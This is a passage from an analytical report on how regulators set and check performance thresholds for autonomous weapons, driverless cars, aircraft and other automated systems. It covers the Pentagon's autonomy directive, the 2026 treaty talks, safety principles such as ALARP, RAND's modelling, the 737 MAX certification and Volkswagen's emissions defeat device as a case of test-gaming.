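A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles belongs to the second group. The exemption makes sense because the crew may have only seconds to react and the target is a missile rather than a person. A supervised autonomous weapon that fires at people gets no exemption, even if it is used only to defend a base.

A weapon's classification determines how closely officials examine it, as with Tesla's driver assistance. Homing missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's seeker turns on. The classification can therefore depend on how soldiers plan to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. The directive doesn't cover mines, although a mine, like an autonomous weapon, attacks without an operator choosing the victim.

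### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

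A commander who orders drones to attack warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for the next six hours has exercised judgment, even without seeing any of the targets. A similar order for a town would leave far more decisions to the drones, and the reviewers would have to decide whether it left too many. They could reasonably count less human involvement as appropriate for a weapon that had performed well in tests, but the department doesn't specify how much less.

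### The two senior reviews

Three officials must approve the weapon before development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, for which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. The table shows the main things the officials must verify.

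| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and procedures allow for it |
| Time and place | The weapon will stay within the commander's limits, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate item |
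| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests "assess" the weapon's performance and reliability, but the directive doesn't set a level that the results must reach. A general policy statement earlier in the directive says that testing should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, but the reviewers decide how good the results must be.

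All the reviewers work for the Department of Defense, which wants the weapon and will use it if they approve it. EASA, by contrast, doesn't fly the airliners it certifies.

### Testing and retesting

The department requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. If engineers change the software after the first operational trials, testers must check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states, which are conditions of the system they haven't examined. The department's director of testing can order extra tests for each new state, or a new operational test of the whole weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that the weapon would also need retesting if machine learning changed its behaviour.

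A modified weapon needs new senior reviews only if it differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the countermeasures expected from the enemy. This is stricter than California's rule on robotaxi software. But "substantially" is open to interpretation, and speed matters more in war than in running robotaxis. The department wants weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly when they behave in unintended ways, and each correction creates a new version that somebody has to test.

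### Why there is no number

The directive sets no "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing their creation. The department therefore apparently expected to have numerical standards. Individual weapons programmes may have their own numerical requirements.

Failures are hard to count partly because they depend on what the commander wanted. The department most wants to avoid an "unintended engagement", which means using force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, or causing unacceptable collateral damage. Destroying a particular lorry could be a success under one set of orders and a failure under another, so testers have to specify the orders before they can count failures.

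The enemy can also change the failure rate, which must be constant for the zero-failure bound to hold. An enemy who discovers that a painted sheet makes a drone attack the wrong vehicle will use painted sheets everywhere, whereas fog doesn't adapt to an autopilot. Even 500 trials without a mistake provide little evidence about how a drone will respond to a trick that the testers never tried.

A weapon that never fires would cause no unintended engagements, but it would also be useless. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. A level that is acceptable for a weapon that intercepts missiles over the open sea may be far too high for one that targets snipers in a city.

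These are good reasons not to set one number for all weapons, but weaker reasons for having no number for a particular weapon in a particular setting. The FDA sets different goals for each eye-screening system, and the department could likewise set a maximum rate of wrong targets for each weapon, against a stated list of countermeasures, before testing begins. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the tests were realistic and whether the military benefit justified the remaining risk, but they could no longer decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

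### Waivers and the public record

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that phrase or set an expiry date for a waiver. The waiver doesn't cover the separate requirements for testing and a legal review, so a weapon that skips the senior reviews should still go through both.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 financial year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Until the end of 2029, an earlier law also requires an annual report to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

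Little is publicly known about how the reviews work in practice. By 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, officials had not required any weapon to undergo senior review. The exemptions probably explain much of this, since they covered most of the obvious uses of autonomy at the time, such as homing missiles and missile defence. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews would stop a bad weapon.

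### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump issued a memorandum ordering a rewrite of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Three days later, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that Trump was directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called instead for an update to the definitions, because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

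As of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, the department appears not to have published a revised directive. If it changes the directive without publishing the new text, it must still notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain its reasons. The department is preparing to use more autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for establishing it.

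In the Senate, Ruben Gallego has asked questions about the rewrite, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed have put forward a bill. A Senate committee has also approved its own provisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but committee approval doesn't make them law. If Congress enacted the review requirements, the department could no longer drop them on its own authority.

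### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of new and modified weapons.

Article 36 sets no test method or pass mark. Countries don't have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks the results. In effect, countries certify their own weapons, and no regulator can order a recall.

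Lawyers reviewing a rifle mostly ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether a soldier can aim it, because the soldier remains responsible for deciding whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon makes part of that decision, so the lawyers also need evidence of how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. If it identifies armoured vehicles reliably in the desert but sometimes mistakes buses for them in towns, the lawyers could approve it only for the desert, which would give it an operational design domain. But the protocol doesn't specify what error rate would make the weapon too indiscriminate for towns.

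### The 2026 treaty talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the limits on mines. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group agreed in September 2026 on elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether the instrument should be binding.

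The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Under a compromise, the experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and countries will then decide whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

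Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and regards the outcome as a failure, while the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a "significant step forward".

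The dispute was about whether to have binding rules, not how well a weapon should perform. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. It wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Unlike a performance threshold, such rules would not exempt a weapon from human control for doing well in tests.

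### Arkin's case for a human baseline

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, would let weapons qualify for that exemption. In the 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has positively identified its target, and it doesn't act out of fear or revenge. Arkin pointed to a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

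Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against encoded rules and blocks any that they don't permit. In later work, Arkin favoured a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the law at least as well as soldiers, and expected them to be used first in narrow missions such as countering snipers. This amounts to a performance threshold with a human baseline and a limited operational design domain.

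Autonomous weapons could need far less test data than driverless cars. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack a civilian in 1% of engagements. A weapon would then need only 300 engagements without such a mistake to show, by the zero-failure bound, that it does no worse.

But nobody knows how many errors soldiers make per engagement. The survey measured only attitudes and admitted misconduct. The 300 engagements would also have to resemble real combat, with wounded soldiers, people trying to surrender and children carrying things that look like guns. Testers can't put real civilians in front of a live weapon. Simulations and dummies can help, but an error rate measured on dummies may not hold for frightened people.

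The choice of baseline also matters, because a machine could beat an average that includes criminals, such as soldiers who kill prisoners out of revenge, while still making mistakes that no careful soldier would. UN and British vehicle regulators rejected the average driver as a baseline for a similar reason. A software flaw can also recur in every copy of a weapon until someone corrects it, whereas a soldier's misjudgment affects one patrol. If cheap autonomous weapons lead armies to launch more attacks, total civilian deaths could rise even as the error rate per attack falls.

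Some of the benefits that Arkin describes don't require removing the human. The Congressional Research Service cites another American government paper from 2018, which argued that automated target identification could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. An operator could use the same software and still make the final decision. The case for full autonomy is strongest where an operator can't make that decision, for instance when the enemy has jammed the communications link or an attack leaves too little time.

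### Decisions that may require a human

The philosopher Peter Asaro rejects Arkin's threshold, and his objection holds however well the machine performs. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2012 article in the International Review of the Red Cross, he argued that killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether it is justified in the particular case. He compared this to a criminal trial, where a computer might convict fewer innocent people than juries do, but a defendant could still object that no person had weighed the evidence or asked whether the law should apply.

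Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, takes a similar position for the Red Cross, insisting that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Since 2021 the organisation has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable, a practical concern that better testing could in principle resolve. It has also recommended banning those that target people, partly on ethical grounds that no test result would remove.

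The main difficulty for Asaro's view is that it could lead to more civilian deaths. If soldiers would mistakenly kill ten civilians in a battle and machines would kill five, insisting on soldiers would mean five more deaths. Asaro could reply that people have a right not to be killed without human deliberation, and that saving others doesn't override it. That reply is less convincing when the deaths would be accidental either way, because the civilians at risk would presumably prefer whichever option led to fewer mistakes.

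It is also unclear how specific the human decision has to be. Artillery crews have long killed people they couldn't see. If a commander's decision to shell a trench is specific enough, a decision to send a drone against the same trench for ten minutes might be too. An operator who approves a machine's targets every few seconds, by contrast, is formally in control but may deliberate very little. The objection is most persuasive against weapons that search for people over a wide area or a long time, because the commander then knows least about whom the weapons will kill.

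### Whether proportionality can be measured

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Testers can score much of this because they know whether a vehicle in a test is a tank or a bus. The laws also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. This rule of proportionality is much harder to test.

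Attackers must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and only the predictions of harm can be tested. A weapon could predict that destroying an ammunition store would kill two civilians, and investigators could check many such predictions against what happened. But accurate predictions don't show whether two deaths would be excessive. That depends on how much the store mattered to the battle, and there is no agreed way to weigh ammunition against lives. Counting the dead after an attack doesn't settle whether it was lawful either, because its lawfulness depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand.

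Testers could compare the machine's decisions with those of experts, as the IDx-DR trial did. But the Wisconsin readers graded a disease by established criteria, and experts on proportionality have much less guidance. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal in 2000 thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same weight to military advantage and civilian injury. It also expected commanders to disagree with one another in close cases. A machine that matched one panel of experts might therefore not match another.

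Testers can still check the clear cases. Nearly everyone would forbid destroying a full apartment block to kill one sentry, and a weapon that would do so should fail. Testers could also check for consistency by adding civilians to a scenario and changing nothing else. A weapon that held fire in the original scenario should also hold fire in the new one. These tests would rule out some dangerous weapons, but passing them wouldn't show that a weapon could handle the close cases.

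An army could have a commander make the comparison instead of the machine. The commander could decide in advance, for example, that a particular target justifies a risk to at most two civilians, and the weapon would attack only if it predicted no more than that. Testers could measure how often its attacks exceeded the limit. The limit would need to expire quickly, because the military advantage can vanish while the weapon is searching, for instance if the enemy abandons an ammunition store.

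## Who sets the threshold and how high it should be

In the US Department of Defense, the same officials decide how well an autonomous weapon must perform and whether it meets that standard. Civilian regulators often do both too.

| Case | Who sets the level | Who judges whether a system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | EASA and the FAA | The same agencies |
| Driverless cars, UN rules | A forum of governments in general terms, the maker in detail | A national approval authority |
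| Driverless cars, Britain | Parliament sets two aims, ministers write the principles | The Secretary of State for Transport |
| Driverless cars, California | The DMV | The DMV |
| Eye-screening software | The FDA, in talks with each applicant | The FDA |
| Prescribing software, Utah | A state office, by contract and without a pass mark | The same office |
| Scattered mines | Treaty negotiators | The country that uses them |
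| Autonomous weapons, US | Defence officials, case by case | The same officials |

No legislature in the table set a numerical threshold. The British Parliament came closest, but it left ministers to say what careful and competent driving means. A regulator can revise a figure faster than a legislature can, though with less public debate. International committees can open many markets at once, but only with wording that every government accepts, which helps explain why the UN vehicle rules are vague.

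Standards organisations also set thresholds. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 sorts the safety functions of electronic equipment into four levels, the strictest of which allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of continuous operation. But the applicant often decides which level a particular function needs, based on its own estimate of how bad a failure would be.

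### Principles for choosing a level

Under French railway engineers' GAMAB rule (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), a new railway must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. French law now uses "equivalent" instead of "good", which gives the acronym GAME, and applies the rule to driverless passenger and freight services on roads. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), from the state service that oversees ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to comply. The operator of a driverless shuttle can choose a reference system, such as an ordinary bus service, list the differences and show that they leave the overall risk no higher. If nothing comparable exists for some part of the system, the operator does a specific safety study of that part. Type approval of the vehicle isn't enough, because the comparison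 covers the whole service on a particular route, including risks other than collisions.

The required level rises over time because the comparison must take account of current engineering practice and past experience. Its weakness is that the standard depends on the reference chosen. Bus passengers are far less likely to die per mile than car passengers, so a small driverless shuttle has a lower standard to meet if its operator can compare it with a taxi rather than a bus. The British target for automatic landing similarly limited the added risk to no more than equipment failures already caused.

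British railway companies must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. A company must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose fitting an extra sensor to a fleet of shuttles would cost £2 million and prevent one death over the fleet's life. If officials value preventing a death at about £2 million, the company must fit the sensor. If the sensor had only a 1% chance of preventing a death, its cost would be 100 times its benefit, and the company could refuse.

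According to *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017), companies can also rely on established good practice or, in some simple cases, on judgement. Engineers often plot risks on a coloured grid of probability against severity, with acceptable risks in green. *Is it safe enough?* (2014), a paper for a railway safety conference in Berlin, points out that the grid's users choose the values along its edges themselves.

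ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") can require improvements to a machine that is already much safer than whatever it replaces. It is an awkward performance threshold because the required level of safety changes whenever a sensor becomes cheaper, so an applicant can't know in advance what level will be enough.

Britain and the UN chose to require that automated vehicles match a good human driver, which gives applicants a more stable target. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents told the Department for Transport in September 2025 that the standard of a careful and competent driver should be "a floor, not a ceiling", because even good drivers have lapses.

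A fixed multiple of human safety is the easiest principle to explain but the hardest to justify. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, note that proposals have ranged from twice to 100 times as safe, without a scientific foundation. Higher multiples also take longer to prove. Under the zero-failure bound, a fleet would need to drive almost 1.4 billion miles without a death to show that it is five times as safe as American drivers, which is five times the distance needed to show that it is equally safe.

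The choice of principle can decide whether a car gets approval. Suppose a robotaxi has half the death rate of human drivers in its city, but its maker has left out a cheap sensor that would prevent more deaths. It passes the French test if the reference is an ordinary taxi. It fails ALARP because of the missing sensor, and it fails a fivefold requirement because it only halves the death rate. Nobody can tell whether it matches a careful and competent driver without an estimate of how often such drivers kill people.

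### RAND's case for releasing cars early

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares two policies for driverless cars. One allows their sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any of the conditions Kalra and Groves explored. At best, both policies led to about the same number of deaths, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

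The main part of the calculation is a multiplication. Ignoring changes in how much people drive, the number of lives that driverless cars save in a year is

D × s × q

where D is the number of deaths there would be if humans did all the driving, s is the share of miles that machines drive, and q is how much safer the machines are. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. With 1% of the miles, cars that were 10% safer would save 37 lives a year, and cars that were 90% safer would save 333. With 80% of the miles, the safer cars would save more than 26,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes decades after release, when the cars are both common and very safe.

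RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares one pair from the 500 scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, drive 80% of all miles after 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

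A simplified version, with D fixed at 37,000 and s rising in a straight line, gives about 780,000 lives saved for early release and 400,000 for waiting. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which allow for growing traffic, but the ratio is almost the same. The result depends heavily on q. If the early cars stayed only 10% safer, early release would save about 90,000 lives by 2070, less than a quarter as many as waiting. The early cars would have to become at least 46% safer by 2035 for early release to save more lives than waiting.

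That comparison puts early release at a disadvantage because it assumes that nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 if release is delayed and never arrive if it is early. Early release could cause such a difference only if it held back later progress or adoption. RAND assumes the reverse, that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) state that the model doesn't predict the rate of improvement. The user supplies both that rate and the speed of adoption. RAND also discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and says that this did not influence the report.

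### How early release could backfire

Experience on the road gives engineers data, but they still have to find and correct faults. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent this. A company that already has permission to sell may also spend its money on expansion instead of safety. A regulator can counter this by raising the threshold on a published schedule, so that a car 10% safer than a human driver qualifies this year but not in five years.

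Early crashes may also put people off self-driving cars. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, cite polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, just after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They argue that promises of safety can make the reaction worse, because people resent harm from a product that was supposed to protect them. In one experiment they describe, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself.

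Kalra accepts the danger and thinks the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Cruise never recovered from its 2023 crash, but Waymo kept expanding, so public anger may damage one company without stopping the industry.

Another objection is that a threshold based only on total deaths could allow more pedestrian deaths. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 800 people in cars and 200 pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 650 and 250. Total deaths would fall by 10%, enough to satisfy RAND's early policy, but pedestrian deaths would rise by a quarter. Those pedestrians didn't buy the cars and may never ride in one. A regulator therefore needs a separate limit on the risk to people outside the vehicle, which the British draft principles partly provide.

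Pedestrians and cyclists may welcome driverless cars because they suffer from human drivers' mistakes. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed such cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Their support presumably depends on the cars making the streets safer for them.

### What the public demands

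Shariff and colleagues surveyed 1,745 Americans and asked half of them how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that was 10% safer. People who rated their own driving highly demanded more safety, and most respondents rated theirs highly. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

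That belief could be true, because a few very bad drivers could cause most accidents. But in a second survey, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, and half of all drivers can't be in the top quarter. Shariff and colleagues then told some participants in an experiment about this common illusion. These participants rated themselves lower and accepted less safe human taxi drivers, but the level of safety they required of self-driving cars did not fall significantly.

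Liu and colleagues asked about 1,000 people in China and South Korea whether each of a series of death rates was acceptable. One group judged the rates for human-driven cars and the other for self-driving cars. By comparing the rates that equal shares of each group accepted, the researchers inferred that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

A regulator shouldn't simply adopt such answers because, taken literally, they would require the government to ban human driving. In the same survey, half of the Korean participants accepted a risk from human driving of one death a year per 100,000 people, but the real rate was more than eight times as high. For self-driving cars, the rate that half of them accepted was 38 times lower than that real rate.

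Public views on the threshold also depend on the question asked. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a British survey of 1,000 people in which 37% were willing to use a vehicle as safe as a careful and competent driver, and about three-quarters would use one that was much safer. But TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents would support widespread adoption if it cut serious injuries and deaths by 5%. People seem to set a higher standard for vehicles they would use themselves than for allowing them on the country's roads, which is what an authority granting permission decides.

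The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six British workshops about the careful and competent driver, attended by 84 drivers and non-drivers from Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard. The share who thought a careful and competent driver was a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, although 11% still disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that a chart shown to participants, which placed this driver well above average, may have raised support.

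Participants still disagreed about how high the "careful and competent" standard was. One thought that half of all drivers met it, while others wanted it set at the level of the top 5%. Most drivers in the workshops considered the majority of motorists careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. When the organisers described road incidents, participants rarely excused the driver, so some apparently expected a careful and competent driver to avoid nearly every crash.

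They agreed much more about who should decide. They wanted the government to set the standard and an independent body to check it, and nobody suggested that companies should do either. When the researchers asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real crash data. This fits one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which people were less willing to accept the risk from a self-driving car than from an equally safe taxi driver. The main reason was that they trusted the car less.

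### The Boeing 737 MAX

A government certificate may rest largely on the manufacturer's judgement. American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could check the company's designs on the agency's behalf, while an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it activated. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

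The FAA knew that MCAS existed but had delegated approval of its safety assessment to Boeing, and key FAA staff did not know how powerful the system had become. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA group responsible for pilot training had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that the system had been extended. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice that two of its employees had deceived that group.

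Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within about four seconds, so it did not rate the failure as catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have triggered the one-in-a-billion requirement and a rule that no single fault may cause such a failure, which would have ruled out relying on one sensor. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing's choice of category determined which of the government's numerical thresholds applied.

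A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA's delegation of safety work to Boeing can't explain the decision to keep the fleet flying, since the FAA had made the estimate itself.

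Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature. The agency also approves the manufacturer's delegates individually, and the act prohibits managers from interfering with their work.

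Congress kept delegation, partly because of the cost of ending it. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The sum is large for the agency but less so for the industry, which could pay it through fees, as applicants already do for EASA certification.

A regulator with more money would still lack the knowledge of the engineers who designed the system. Those engineers can find weaknesses that an outsider would miss, but their employer controls their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. An expert panel set up under the 2020 act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against delegates but had not eliminated them.

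The conflict of interest matters less when a test has a clear answer. If a delegate measures whether a bracket holds a specified load, an FAA engineer can repeat the measurement. An estimate of how fast a surprised pilot will react is much easier to skew, and so is the choice of a reference system or a model of a careful driver. A regulator with limited staff could therefore leave routine measurements to the applicant and examine these judgments itself. France requires an approved outside body to assess an operator's safety demonstration, but that body may hesitate to fail a customer if it depends on repeat business.

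## How applicants pass without performing, and what stops them

For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. This is the best-documented case of gaming, which means passing a test without having the performance it is meant to show.

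### How the software detected a test

Regulators test a car's emissions indoors, on rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a speed schedule that the regulator has published. The American schedule for city driving lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the schedule is public, an independent laboratory can repeat the test, but a manufacturer also knows exactly what the car will have to do.

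Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, decoded the program in the engine computer, which Bosch made for Volkswagen. When the engine starts, the program sets a variable that Bosch's documents call the "acoustic condition", which in effect means that the car may be in a test. For each of several test schedules, the program stores the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered after a given time moving, and it checks the car's actual distance against these limits. Once the car has gone outside the limits for every schedule, the program clears the variable and the engine switches to its dirtier road settings.

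Volkswagen's software first stored seven of these profiles, and versions from 2009 onwards stored ten. Three of the ten included a check on the steering wheel. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, the car could not be on rollers, because nobody needs to steer there.

The program treats every journey as a test until it can rule that out. Wrongly assuming a test only reduces the car's performance a little, whereas missing a real one would expose the cheating. General Motors had used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine computer changed the fuel mixture when it was on, which pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

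### A $69,000 road test

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on California roads with portable instruments. The award was about $69,000, and the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university's team.

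*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that, on five routes, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit. But both Volkswagens passed on the rollers at California's laboratory, where the Jetta emitted about half the limit and the Passat less than 40% of it.

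Three cars are a tiny sample, and the BMW's result on the hills shows that high emissions on the road don't by themselves prove cheating. The contrast between the road and the laboratory was much harder to explain. A less thorough team could still have missed it, because the Passat met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control set to 120 km/h, although it averaged six times the limit over a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

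The EPA's own checks on cars in use had not indicated a problem. After the EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Luck played a major role in the discovery, according to Thiruvengadam's slides, which is a reason to doubt the regulators' system.

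### What a predictable test rewards

The EPA had seen almost the same trick in the 1990s. Makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) explains. They programmed the engines to pass that test but to favour fuel economy over clean exhaust after a period of steady driving. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess nitrogen oxide emissions at more than a million tons, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. In 1998 the makers agreed to pay $83 million.

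Coglianese and Nash tell this history in full in *The Law of the Test*, a 2017 law review article. They conclude that a performance rule "facilitates, if not invites" this behaviour, because firms that are free to choose any means of compliance can choose one that works only in the test. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on the quality of its test. They want regulators to work out in advance how firms could respond to a test, and to keep looking for evasion after the firms have passed.

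The Independent Institute, an American think tank, sides with the engine makers, pointing out that the EPA had approved the electronic controls and that the engines passed the EPA's own tests. This would be a fair complaint if the law only required passing the test. But American law also bans any "defeat device", meaning one that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, with a few exceptions such as protecting the engine. None of the rules described earlier for driverless cars or medical software so plainly bans behaving differently when tested.

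### Six ways to game a threshold

Applicants can attack almost any part of a threshold regime.

| Way of gaming | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to known scenarios | The test | Volkswagen's stored schedules |
| Collecting easy miles | The match between the test and the operational design domain | The M85 submunition on Norway's gravel range |
| Retrying until a pass | The statistics | A car that repeats a test until it gets lucky |
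| Choosing a label outside the regime | The prohibition | Tesla's driver assistance in California |
| Withholding evidence | The judge, and the power to withdraw | Cruise's account of its 2023 crash |
| Hidden human help | The claim that the machine performs alone | Remote staff for robotaxis |

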